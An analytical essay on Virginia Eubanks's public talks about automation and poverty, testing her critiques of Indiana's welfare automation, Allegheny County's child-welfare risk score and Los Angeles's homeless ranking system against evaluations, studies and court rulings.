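# Virginia Eubanks's Interviews and Public Talks on Automation and Poverty

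## Who Virginia Eubanks is and where she has made her case

Virginia Eubanks is an American political scientist and investigative journalist who studies how automated decision-making affects people on public aid. She is an associate professor at the University at Albany, State University of New York, and spent fifteen years as a welfare rights organizer alongside people who depend on that aid. Her best-known book, *Automating Inequality*, came out in January 2018. It covers three places in the United States where public agencies used software to help decide which poor families get help and which get investigated. Over the next several years, she explained the book to general audiences on the radio, in podcasts, in bookshops and lecture halls, and once at a parliamentary hearing.

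Eubanks returns to three ideas in those talks. She calls the new systems a "digital poorhouse", after the institutions American counties built in the 1800s to confine people who asked for help. She fears they work as an "empathy override", letting people leave to a machine a decision whose human consequences they would rather not face. She also warns that tools tried out on poor people will be used on everyone else.

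Her examples come from American welfare programs. Medicaid is public health insurance for people with low incomes. Food stamps, now officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program or SNAP, help poor households buy groceries with money loaded onto a plastic card. Both are means-tested, so only people whose income or assets fall below a limit qualify. Traditionally, a caseworker checked whether they did. Caseworkers are public employees who handle families' applications and often follow the same family for years. The federal government pays for most of this, alone or together with the states, but local offices run it. Eubanks pointed out in UVA Data Points' *A Conversation with Virginia Eubanks* (2023) that this makes the system hard to study, because a child welfare agency in one county may work quite differently from one in the next.

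### From web programming to the YWCA

Eubanks started out in technology. Around 1995 she was writing HTML, the code behind web pages, on contract for the technology publisher CNET in the San Francisco Bay Area. She told UVA Data Points that the hard question at her job interview was whether she used ordered or unordered lists. Friends from tech work would ask, only half joking, whether she had made her first million yet. She was also organizing for economic justice, and she could see public housing disappearing from San Francisco while people around her talked about technology solving the world's social problems. In 1997 she moved to Troy, a small city in upstate New York. The region launched an economic development plan called Tech Valley that year, and she heard the same promises again.

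In Troy she began a five-year project with about ninety poor and working-class women who lived at the local YWCA. She describes it as participatory action research, in which the researcher studies a problem together with a community and must give up some control over the questions. At first she gave up little. She arrived with the standard diagnosis of the time, the "digital divide", which held that poor people's trouble with technology was having too little of it, and she began building technology resources for the women. Two years in, they told her that they loved her and thought she was sweet, but that "all of your questions are stupid" and had nothing to do with their lives.

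They explained that technology was already everywhere in their lives. They met it in low-wage high-tech jobs, in the criminal justice system and at the welfare office, and much of it was demeaning or existed to control them, which more computers would not have changed. Eubanks wrote up the project in *Digital Dead End* (2011). She thinks, a little guiltily, that the best part of the book is its appendix, about sixty pages of meeting minutes and teaching exercises.

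The correction also changed how she reports. In the UAlbany News Podcast episode *Automating Inequality, with Virginia Eubanks*, she said she did 105 interviews for *Automating Inequality* and talked to designers, administrators, economists, policymakers and frontline caseworkers. But she began every story with the people who see themselves as the system's targets. They spoke on the record, under their own names, even though they had a lot to lose, as some were dealing with child protective services at the time.

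Eubanks has retold these three stories ever since. In 2006 Indiana set out to automate decisions about who qualifies for Medicaid, food stamps and cash aid, and moved its caseworkers from county offices to regional call centers. Los Angeles County uses a "coordinated entry" system that ranks homeless people by vulnerability and tries to match them with available housing. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a statistical model to estimate which children may suffer abuse or neglect in the future.

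Indiana came first, partly because the state's lawsuit with its contractor, IBM, left unusually good records. Eubanks says she picked Los Angeles and Allegheny because they have some of the best tools around. By her account, their designers meant well, opened the models to inspection, kept them in public hands and consulted people who would use them, but families still found the tools dangerous. She told the UAlbany podcast that listeners sometimes roll their eyes and accuse her of collecting the worst cases to sell a scary book.

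That is a fair reply to the charge of hunting for horror stories, but it doesn't make the three cases a representative sample. Eubanks knows that she could have given a more favorable picture by choosing three systems elsewhere, as KIOS (2018) reported when it carried her NPR interview. Her choice does allow her to argue that good intentions and open design are not enough, but three cases can't show how often automation in welfare goes wrong.

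### Who counts as an expert

From the YWCA onwards Eubanks has held that the people on the receiving end of a system are experts on it. The bluntest version comes from the UAlbany podcast: "you don't actually need to know the sophisticated workings of machine learning" to make good decisions about how to govern social programs. (Machine learning is software that works out its rules from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.)

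Eubanks argues that people who deal with welfare offices may not know an outcome variable from a predictive variable, but they know what agencies have done with their data before, make good guesses about what is happening to it now, and can often foresee how a new tool will interact with money and power in their community. During an interview in Virginia, she was listing technical terms that such people supposedly don't know when she got stuck halfway through "random forest". The interviewer supplied the word, and she laughed that she had written a book about it.

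She also describes what she calls "math washing". Officials would describe a system as algorithmic from end to end, and she repeatedly found that one of the steps was a person in a room pressing buttons. A critic who waits to understand the mathematics may be studying the wrong part. Her last reason is that technical obscurity keeps the public out of political decisions. Agencies treat these tools as administrative upgrades, but she sees them as "political decision making machines". For a child welfare tool, she would consult parents and children as well as caseworkers, administrators and nonprofits.

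Eubanks had explored a related idea in a book she published with Alethia Jones in 2014. It was about the organizer Barbara Smith, an early member of the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists in the 1970s. According to Eubanks, the collective's members claimed a right to organize from their own experience and thought this would produce better politics for others too, because they faced several kinds of oppression at once.

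I think most readers will accept Eubanks's claim where it concerns governing. A parent needs no statistics to have a view on whether the county should score families at all, or on which mistakes are too cruel to risk. But interviews can't settle whether the score is accurate, or whether caseworkers did any better without it. Eubanks relies on numbers herself, including a 54 percent rise in denials in her case against Indiana and, on NPR, figures about whom people report in her case against the Allegheny model. Her method also has a built-in gap, because a family that got food stamps faster through an online form has little reason to see itself as a target and so is less likely to have a story in the book.

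### The talks, 2018 to 2022

Eubanks began her public campaign on 17 January 2018 at the research institute Data & Society in New York, where she discussed the book with the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the investigative journalist Julia Angwin in *Databite No. 106*. She lists more than sixty events for that year. Many of the early ones were in bookshops and public libraries, from Milwaukee to New Orleans, and she often shared the stage with local organizers. She also made her argument on the radio, on NPR's *All Things Considered* in February and on the Wharton business school's show. By autumn she was speaking to software developers in Nashville, librarians in Massachusetts and social workers in Helsinki.

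Eubanks described the same problem to each audience but asked different things of them. Three pieces in her own press archive are dated 29 January 2018. For Australia's ABC, she offered data scientists a kind of Hippocratic oath made of two questions: does the system increase the self-determination of poor and working people, and would anyone tolerate it if it were aimed at somebody else? In the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, she wanted to replace the word "privacy" with "self-determination", because privacy was "not even the fifth thing" her interviewees brought up. They wanted to decide for themselves how to raise their children, spend their money and choose where to live. On Brian Lehrer's New York radio show, she said that caseworkers' discretion was passing to economists and programmers.

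Eubanks told UVA Data Points that one of the first things data science students ask for at her lectures is, in effect, a five-point plan for avoiding what her book describes. She tells them she doesn't have one, because the problems are older than the software, and that anyone building a tool for homeless services should meet some homeless people.

Eubanks thought her book about welfare offices reached so many people because of its timing. She said it came out just as middle-class professionals with little experience of public services were getting anxious about the databases in their own lives and wondering what Facebook was doing with their data. That is plausible, but the best-known trigger for such worries, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data, came slightly too late to explain the first wave of interest. It broke in mid-March 2018, after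 NPR, Vox, *The Atlantic* and the *Financial Times* had all covered her. By her own count, a dozen or more good books on the hazards of algorithms also appeared within about a year.

The list of events for 2019 is about half as long, and the audiences are more official. On 17 January she took part in a special hearing of the Dutch House of Representatives in The Hague, under the title of her book. In March she debated with the ethicist Tim Dare in Wellington whether New Zealand was automating inequality, and two days later she spoke in Melbourne as a guest of the Australian Unemployed Workers' Union. In April she attended a Medicaid conference in Little Rock, Arkansas, organized with legal aid lawyers. By the end of the year she was telling an American interviewer about the Australian union's fight against Robodebt, a government scheme that demanded repayment of supposedly overpaid benefits.

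The pandemic moved her talks online. Penn State postponed an April 2020 lecture to October, and over the next two years she spoke by video to medical students in New York and to universities in Canada and Finland. In February 2021 she convened and moderated a session for the anti-poverty movement ATD Fourth World in which people described getting social services through a screen. In October 2022 she returned to Australia to lecture in Brisbane and Melbourne on the automated welfare state, and the following February she gave a keynote in Wichita, Kansas. Her list of talks then has no entries until the summer of 2026. The list isn't complete, but nearly all her dated public statements on automated welfare predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They concern eligibility software, rankings and statistical risk scores.

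Two recordings are older than their release dates suggest. UVA Data Points released its conversation with Eubanks in February 2023, but Lane Rasberry of the University of Virginia recorded it in 2019, almost certainly when Eubanks visited Charlottesville that December. Democracy Works' *A dark side to "laboratories of democracy"* is dated 1 July 2024, but the accompanying text advertises her upcoming Penn State lecture on 1 October 2020. The episode must date from that year, and the later date probably marks a rerun or a move to a new website.

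### The memoir and its tour

Eubanks joked in 2019, when asked about her next book, that she meant to date a project before marrying it, since a book takes her seven or eight years. Her next book, the memoir *A Guide to Open Water Lifesaving*, appeared on 11 August 2026. In it, she describes how attackers beat her partner, J., a few steps from their home, and how she cared for him through post-traumatic stress disorder and eventually developed a form of it herself. Advice from an old lifesaving manual helped where other sources hadn't, and she later took courses in kayak self-rescue, winter survival and lifeguarding.

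Bureaucracy recurs throughout the book, though welfare offices are not its subject. The couple faced suspended health insurance and endless paperwork, and one of the reviews in Book Marks' *A Guide to Open Water Lifesaving* highlights the exhausting work of disputing J.'s medical claims with insurers. Kirkus Reviews (2026) read the book as a plea for better support for trauma survivors.

Eubanks's published schedule for the tour began on 12 August at Red Emma's in Baltimore, where she had also presented *Automating Inequality* in January 2018. It then listed a medical lecture at the University of North Carolina, a Washington event with the president of the National Alliance for Caregiving, and a final stop at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 28 October. The Boston broadcaster GBH's announcement for 31 August, *A Guide to Open Water Lifesaving*, described the evening as a discussion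 of the memoir and referred readers to a 2018 recording for the earlier book. There is no confirmation so far that the later events took place, and no interview from August to December 2026 in which she discusses automation has come to light. She is still working on the subject, as she and Andrea Quijada are the editors of a forthcoming collection of oral histories from automated welfare systems. A University of Pittsburgh talk, *Not a Number*, took its title from the collection.

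## The digital poorhouse: old judgements in new systems

Eubanks uses "digital poorhouse" to mean automated welfare systems that deter, watch and judge people who ask for help, as county poorhouses once did. In each new town she looks up where the poorhouse stood, and she often leaves flowers there, because many had unmarked graveyards. She told UVA Data Points that the one near Charlottesville held 43 inmates in 1899 and that the site was probably now a country club. The one in Troy stood until 1956. Her book originally opened with 93 pages of this history, but her editor persuaded her to cut it to about 25.

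Eubanks gave a short version of the argument on the UAlbany News Podcast. In 1819, she said, Americans decided to make public aid so hard to get that only the most desperate would ask for it. The county poorhouse did this by requiring people who entered to give up their rights to vote, hold office and marry. They often lost their children too. Officials sent the children to richer families to be redeemed, usually through farm or domestic labor. At Tewksbury in Massachusetts, by her figures, as many as 30 percent of the inmates died in a year.

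The poorhouses closed, but Eubanks thinks their main task survived, which was a "moral diagnosis" to separate people who deserve help from people who don't. Welfare agencies began buying computers in the late 1960s and 1970s, just after poor people had won legal protection against the old ways of denying them aid, and access to aid then fell. She calls today's scores and eligibility software "more evolution than revolution" because they do the same sorting. On Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's radio show, she described them as "intensifiers and amplifiers" of processes dating back to at least the 1800s.

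### Did computers cut people off?

Eubanks had expected the digital part of her story to start in the 1990s. At her Data & Society launch, she explained why she moved the start back two decades, according to *Automating Inequality*, a set of notes from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP. The welfare rights movement had overturned several rules that kept people off aid, including "man-in-house" laws, which penalized mothers who had a man living with them, and rules that expected mothers to take jobs. Administrators could no longer discriminate openly, but a backlash and a recession put them under pressure. They commissioned a large set of digital systems, and almost immediately fewer people could get the aid they were legally entitled to.

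The fall in access happened well before Ronald Reagan's "welfare queen" speech, so Reagan can't explain it, though the backlash might. A recession normally makes more people eligible, so a fall in access during one suggests that somebody was turning them away, but a county office told to save money can do that with paper files. A better test would compare states that computerized early with similar states that computerized late, which Eubanks doesn't do in her talks. The timing fits her view that officials used computers to carry out a political decision to spend less, but it doesn't show that aid would have been easier to get without computers.

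### How the idea differs from more familiar complaints

The digital poorhouse is almost the reverse of the digital divide, because the problem is too much contact with demeaning technology, as the women at the Troy YWCA had told Eubanks. Privacy is only part of the problem, since a family can keep its secrets and still lack the "self-determination" that she cares about more.

Eubanks would also object to a system with sound code. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) classes the Allegheny model as a "glass-box" system because auditors can inspect its coefficients and see which variables raise scores. An auditor could find a badly weighted variable that way, but could not determine whether the county should be scoring families at all.

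### From a hotline call to a score

Allegheny is the hard case for Eubanks because she grants its designers so much, including openness, public control and participation.

The county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. It is a predictive risk model, a statistical formula that uses past records to score how likely a future event is. When someone calls the child abuse hotline, a screener records the allegation and the people involved, and judges how serious the risk is and how safe the child seems. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of alleged physical or sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate other reports, such as those of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These made up 79 percent of all reports in 2017, according to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*. For these, the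 screener checks the names against the county's data warehouse and runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20.

The score estimates the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explained in a review of the research. The designers built the model from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014 and could draw on some 800 pieces of information. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the software selects an investigation by default. If it is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is no investigation. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

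The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the warehouse held more than 640 million records on about a million people, from sources including public benefits, mental health and drug treatment services, jails and local schools. Parents who pay for a private therapist or rehab clinic don't generate the same records. Eubanks told Wharton that the tool only has data on families who received public resources. That slightly overstates the case, given the school and jail records, but Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data office, admitted the main point in an interview that Eubanks (2018) quoted: "We definitely oversample the poor."

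Eubanks also describes a feedback loop, in which surveillance produces data, data raises the score, and a higher score brings more surveillance. She met a couple, Angel and Patrick, who had a record partly because they couldn't pay for their daughter's antibiotics. Anonymous callers had also reported them several times. Investigators cleared them, but the county kept a record of every case, and the couple lived in fear of how the algorithm would use it. Eubanks says the tool "confuses parenting-while-poor with poor parenting."

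Outside analysts have found some support for this. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group found that families had no way to amend past data, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both. ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* adds that the tool could label households with disabled members as higher risk, and that another design might discriminate less with no meaningful loss of accuracy. It is unclear how strong the loop is. Measuring it would require following families whose first report was false to see whether the record alone led investigators to return.

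### Whether bias is removed or moved

Eubanks accepts that some caseworkers are racist and that automation can help limit the damage they do. But in NPR's *Automating Inequality*, she said these systems don't remove bias but "simply move it."

Her example was a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know. The first version of the tool predicted whether someone would call the hotline about a child again and whether the child would go into foster care. Screeners saw the highest score from either prediction, so the prediction about calls could determine the score they saw. Eubanks said that callers report Black and biracial families three and a half times as often as white families. A model that predicts calls will partly predict whom people choose to report, whether or not those reports are fair.

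That version ran until November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The county then dropped the repeat-call prediction, and later explained that it "lacked face validity" because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Eubanks was right about that proxy. Foster care placement is a firmer measure, but it too records what an agency and a judge decided, which doesn't always match what happened to a child.

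### The county's reply

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services responded to Eubanks on 31 January 2018. On its project page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, it said that it had invited her in and that her piece had "numerous inaccuracies". She answered in February. The two sides disagreed less about the facts than about how to describe them. The county rejected her statement that a high enough score "automatically triggers an investigation". Eubanks replied that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. She also read the county's statement as showing that using public services raised the score for 55 percent of families, though that leaves many families whose scores didn't rise.

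Another of her figures is weaker evidence. She wrote that the county dismissed 30 percent of the cases the tool had rated highest risk, and she considered this an alarming error rate. But the tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, while a screener decides whether the current allegation amounts to neglect. A screener can therefore correctly dismiss a baseless report about a family that really is at high risk.

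Eubanks had a better case on openness. The county had published its list of variables but refused to give her the weights, which determine how much each variable counts. By 2020 it was offering them on request, according to a county document about a later program (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020).

Eubanks may have conceded too much on participation. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined how official documents on the tool described community involvement. In these documents, the "community" consisted of agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The families whose data went into the tool never appeared as participants. Documents can't prove who actually took part. But Eubanks usually spoke of participation by people who would use the tool, and those people are the call screeners. According to interviews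 the county cited in 2024, even they didn't know which data went into the score.

Eubanks also asked the academics who built the tool what they would do if a later, harsher administration used it to score every family in the county and take children away. They said they would try to get a contract clause giving them the right to say something about it. She asked whether they could install a kill switch instead. Her question is practical because the consequences of a score depend on rules that officials can rewrite. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged that these rules had already changed, "driven by leadership" as well as by staff input and data.

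The ethical case for the tool is that it is more accurate than the screening it replaced. Screeners used to search the same records by hand, and the county found that they had dismissed 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. The philosopher Tim Dare, whom Eubanks later debated in Wellington, reviewed the plan with the social work scholar Eileen Gambrill. They concluded that not using a more accurate method would raise ethical problems, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2017) agreed. If the tool does find endangered children whom screeners miss, its critics have to explain why those children should go without it.

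### What the evaluations found

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, two Stanford researchers working for the county, compared about 31,000 children from before the tool with about 34,000 from after it. They counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or if someone called again within 60 days, and a dismissal as accurate if nobody called again in that time.

Investigations became more accurate, but part of the gain faded, and faster for Black children. Dismissals may have become slightly less accurate. The investigation rate stopped falling, especially for Black children. Eleven screeners who worked through both periods became no more consistent, though the group was probably too small to show much. Allegheny County's press release, *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), listed the improved accuracy among the key findings. But the county had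 changed other screening rules at the same time, and the researchers' definition of accuracy relied on repeat calls, the measure Eubanks had criticized.

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and their colleagues took up the racial gap in 2022. They compared the decisions of screeners who had the tool with what would have happened if the county had simply obeyed it. In their first analysis, the tool alone would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points above that of white children, against 9 points for screeners using it. The county then sent them corrected data, and they reran everything, as Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, reported. These are the new figures:

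| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The simulation sends every child labeled high risk to investigation, which the county never did. It suggests that screeners limited the effect of a disparity in the scores, but the actual gap hardly changed when the county introduced the tool. The tool alone had been 4.5 points more accurate than screeners, but in the rerun it was 2 points less accurate, so the researchers no longer drew a conclusion about which was better.

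Later studies are more favorable to the county. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) reports that a second Stanford evaluation found smaller racial differences after the county introduced the tool and related policies, with some evidence that the racial gap in removals had disappeared. Another study found that the gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points. The county calls that study independent, though two of the tool's builders worked on it.

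Even a gap of zero wouldn't fully answer Eubanks, because these figures cover only children somebody has already reported. If callers report Black and biracial families three and a half times as often, and screeners then treat every report alike, investigators will still visit those families three and a half times as often. A score that draws on past reports can carry forward this imbalance, which existed before the tool.

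The best evidence that such a tool can protect children comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomized trial with 4,681 children in Colorado. The lead designer of Allegheny's tool built the Colorado model with colleagues. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and were randomly assigned to see the family's scores or not. When teams could see the scores, children had 21 percent fewer injury-related hospitalizations, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Teams with the tool also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, but only about 4 percent of the sample was Black.

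The hospital result is a serious challenge to Eubanks because it doesn't depend on repeat calls or removals. But it is a limited defense of Allegheny, because the Colorado county was mostly white and richer than average, and its model relied mainly on past child welfare records, with little of the wider social service data that Eubanks objects to. The Colorado model separated high-risk from low-risk children slightly better than Allegheny's, scoring 0.76 against 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grimon and Mills attribute the difference to a larger training sample. The Colorado model's performance suggests that a county might manage with less information about families' use of public services.

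The workers in Colorado didn't simply follow the scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found similar behavior in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. They ignored middling scores, noticed extreme ones and rarely changed a decision to match the score. Grimon and Mills think the score may have helped by summarizing a family's history, leaving the team more time for the current allegation.

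Allegheny County was still using its tool in 2026. Its Department of Human Services' current project page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. In 2024 the county described it more exactly, as the likelihood that a judge would remove the child. Eubanks's complaint about proxies also applies to the new wording.

### Angwin's objection and the mRelief example

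At the Data & Society launch, Julia Angwin brought up an argument she often has with her husband, who works in international development, over the idea that serving poor people well requires data about them. He had used aerial photographs to locate schools in Nigeria. This could help the people who needed the schools, but it was also surveillance.

Eubanks agreed that easier access to services would be much better than sending people from office to office with forms. But she said that linking agencies' records makes people "hyper-visible", and that some need to stay out of sight to survive. She also doubted that agencies always want data to help people. She said many public assistance budgets include money for "diversion", which means reducing the number of people who claim benefits they are legally entitled to. She told UVA Data Points that the same experts could find eligible people who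 aren't getting aid. She estimated that in some places only about 7 percent of those eligible for cash assistance receive it.

Her counterexample is mRelief, a Chicago organization that helps people claim benefits. She described an online food stamp application in New York that has about 20 screens and asks questions such as how many refrigerators a family owns. At the end, one button sends everything to the state before the applicant knows whether she qualifies. mRelief keeps the answers anonymous, checks whether the applicant is likely to be eligible, and only then asks whether to release her data. Eubanks thinks this small change gives people back some self-determination.

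It is a good answer to Angwin on benefits, because the applicant wants the check. It doesn't apply as easily to a child abuse hotline, where a county can't let an accused parent decide whether anyone looks at the records.

Eubanks's main target is policy. She told UVA Data Points that technology isn't necessarily dangerous in itself, and that the danger lies in "politics, pretending it's not politics". A review with the same title as her book, *Automating Inequality*, summed up her view as a long history of criminalizing poverty that computers make harder to escape. Allegheny fits that description only in part. The county had collected the records since the late 1990s, and screeners were consulting them before the score existed. Switching off the tool would end the scoring but leave the data warehouse, the hotline and the power to investigate in place.

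## Empathy override: letting a machine make the hard decision

The "empathy override" is the use of a machine to avoid facing the human cost of a decision. Eubanks usually describes it as a fear, and she has never claimed to have measured it. She called it "my great fear" on Knowledge at Wharton and one of her "greatest fears" on NPR. On the UAlbany News Podcast, she said she sometimes feared that the systems worked this way "at their worst".

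Her usual example is a caseworker in Los Angeles who has a handful of homes to offer and tens of thousands of homeless people to choose from. She told Wharton that she wouldn't want to be that caseworker, but also didn't want "us to outsource that decision to a machine". By "us" she means the public as well as the welfare office. In *Empathy override*, a radio interview with This Is Hell!, she said that the tools let the country ignore questions of social justice, and that the tools and the politics of austerity "have really grown up together, and rely on each other."

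Eubanks uses "empathy override" for two different mechanisms. The first is lost contact, where officials may find it easier to refuse a family if nobody in the office knows them. Her main example is Indiana. The second is disguised rationing, where software ranks people for scarce help and the shortage starts to look like a technical problem. Her main example of this is Los Angeles.

### How Indiana separated caseworkers from families

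Governor Mitch Daniels announced in 2006 that Indiana would modernize its welfare system. State officials wanted to cut costs and make it easier to apply. They also thought that personal relationships between caseworkers and families invited fraud. Eubanks told NPR that the governor kept bringing up one case, in which two caseworkers had colluded with recipients to take about $8,000. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, by the economists Wu and Meyer (2023), describes a larger fraud of $62,000 involving a caseworker and members of an Indianapolis church. It also reports that Indiana's food stamp error rates were slightly above the national average but below those of neighboring Ohio and Michigan.

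About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to call centers run by IBM. Eubanks said on NPR that the state "replaced" its caseworkers, but she was more exact with UVA Data Points, saying that many of the same people now worked in a call center 50 or 100 miles from home. Instead of looking after a set of families, they took whatever task came next in a computerized queue, so a family who called twice would speak to two different people. Previously, a caseworker who had to turn someone down for food stamps could add that the local food pantry opened on Tuesday nights and tended to run out late in the month, which a stranger in a distant call center wouldn't know.

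Applicants had to complete long forms mostly on their own. If a document was missing or a form contained an error, the state could deny them for "failure to cooperate", even if the state or a contractor had made the mistake. The state didn't say in the denial notice what had gone wrong. Drawing on Eubanks's book, Wu and Meyer report about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost ones by early 2009. Some call center workers were so far behind that they recommended denials early to make their work look more timely.

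Omega Young, a Black woman from Evansville, got a letter in the fall of 2008 telling her to recertify for Medicaid. She missed the telephone appointment because she was in the hospital with ovarian cancer, and she called to explain. The state cut her off anyway, for failure to cooperate. She lost her food stamps and free transportation to medical appointments, and she could no longer afford her medication or her rent. She died on 1 March 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day. According to Eubanks, Young's family doesn't blame the state for her death, but she suffered needlessly while fighting the system. Wu and Meyer cite Indiana's own complaint against IBM, which describes an unnamed patient whose story matches hers.

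The software divided a family's case into pieces, so that no worker had to follow it from beginning to end. Hardly any of this required a machine to judge anyone, because the state kept the final say over who qualified and people in call centers handled the files.

It is less clear whose empathy the new system overrode. Jane Porter Gresham, a longtime caseworker, told Eubanks that she went into social work because she cared about people, and that if she had wanted to work in a factory, she would have. After the change, she felt she was fitting widgets into a box. The job affected her health, and she eventually retired. Gresham still felt for the families but had lost most of her means of helping them. The officials who designed the system may have felt less, but most of them would have had little contact with these families under the old system too.

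### What a million denials can't show

Eubanks's main statistic is that Indiana denied about a million applications in the first three years, 54 percent more than in the three years before. At Wharton she made the stronger claim that "millions of people suffered unnecessarily". The statistic doesn't support this, because one person can be denied several times and some applicants don't qualify.

The three-year statewide count must also include denials that IBM's system had nothing to do with. The system went live in October 2007 and reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties, and IBM lost the contract in December 2009. The recession complicates the count too, because it brought more applications, which usually mean more denials.

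Wu and Meyer avoided these problems by looking at enrollment. They compared the counties that IBM automated with those it never reached, before and after the change. Suppose food stamp enrollment rises from 100 to 120 in counties that keep their caseworkers, and from 100 to 102 in counties that lose them. Enrollment in the automated counties has grown slightly, but it is 15 percent lower than if it had grown as it did elsewhere. The method works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their food stamp enrollment had moved almost in parallel for 18 years, and the results held up when the researchers left out flooded counties or compared Indiana with other states.

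The records covered nearly three million recipients. TANF, or Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, is the cash aid program.

| Program | How often recipients recertify | Enrollment gap after one year | Gap six years after rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | Every 6 months | −24% | None |
| Food stamps (SNAP) | Every 6 to 12 months | −15% | −3% (not statistically significant) |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | −4% | −2% |

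The losses were largest where people had to prove their eligibility most often, because every renewal was another chance for something to go wrong without a caseworker to fix it. The same pattern appeared among people who had been receiving all three benefits before the rollout, so it wasn't because people on cash aid were worse at paperwork. Over the next three years, this group's enrollment fell by 11.5 percent for cash aid, 4.2 percent for food stamps, and hardly at all for Medicaid.

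The people who dropped off food stamps in automated counties were poorer and more often disabled than those who dropped off elsewhere. But successful new applicants were also poorer, so the system seems to have deterred better-off applicants. Indiana's overpayment rate fell sharply compared with the national rate, and Wu and Meyer think some of the people the system screened out were probably ineligible. The state got some of the accuracy it wanted, but many of the neediest people already on aid lost their benefits.

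This supports Eubanks's account of the harm much better than her own figure does. But it can't isolate the effect of losing a caseworker, because the same counties also had jammed phone lines, lost documents and stricter treatment of errors. A well-staffed call center might have done much less damage.

### Who won the lawsuit

Eubanks said at Wharton that the contract was worth $1.4 billion, while one account of a talk gives $1.16 billion. The Indiana Supreme Court put it at $1.3 billion over ten years.

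At Wharton, her account of the lawsuit ended with IBM winning the first round. In 2012 a trial judge awarded the company $12 million on top of the $40 million the state already owed it, remarking that "Neither party deserves to win this case", according to Law360's *IBM Wins Battle Over $1.4B Ind. Welfare Contract* (2012). But the state supreme court reversed the main finding in March 2016. According to Indiana Office of Court Services' *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016), the court held that IBM had materially breached the contract, and that the recession and natural disasters were no excuse because the contract provided ways to deal with them.

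The trial court then set the state's damages at $128 million. In August 2017, before Eubanks's book came out, it subtracted what Indiana owed IBM and ordered the company to pay $78.2 million. Justice David (2019), writing for the Indiana Supreme Court in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*, affirmed that judgment in June 2019. That October, the court's order on rehearing, *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019), changed only the date from which interest on IBM's share would run.

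Nearly all of the damages, $125 million, covered the state's extra costs of moving to a "hybrid" system, which returned eligibility decisions to local offices and gave families more face-to-face contact with staff. One justice dissented because IBM had never agreed to provide that. The courts were deciding whether IBM had kept its contract, so the case doesn't settle how many families Indiana wrongly denied.

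### Ten homes for twenty people

Los Angeles began its coordinated entry system in 2013, and its supporters called it the Match.com of homeless services. When Eubanks described it on the radio in 2018, the county had 58,000 homeless people, three quarters of them without any shelter. Each person's survey answers placed them on a scale from most to least vulnerable. The questions covered unprotected sex, running drugs for money, thoughts of harming themselves or others, and outstanding warrants. By her account, 168 agencies could see the answers, and the police could get some of the information just by asking.

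Eubanks said that people like Gary Boatwright, who took the survey, felt they had to incriminate themselves for "a slightly better lottery number for housing". If they didn't get housing, they stayed on the street, where storing their belongings or drinking a beer could get them arrested. The survey counted jail as housing, so someone who had been jailed could get a lower score and wait longer.

Eubanks likes to quote the public interest lawyer Gary Blasi, who said that homelessness is "not a systems engineering problem, it's a carpentry problem." Suppose a city has 10 homes and 20 people who need one. Drawing names from a hat would house, on average, five of the ten people in most danger, while a perfect ranking would house all ten. The ranking could save lives, but ten people would still be left outside. Better administration can house more people only if some of the homes would otherwise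 stand empty.

The shortage is now worse. The January 2026 count found 73,040 homeless people in the county, about a quarter more than Eubanks's figure, according to LAist's *After 2 years of declines* (2026). Crosstown's *Four charts on the Los Angeles homelessness crisis* (2026) reported that about 49,000 of them were living on the streets. The total was up 1.2 percent from the previous year, within the margin of error.

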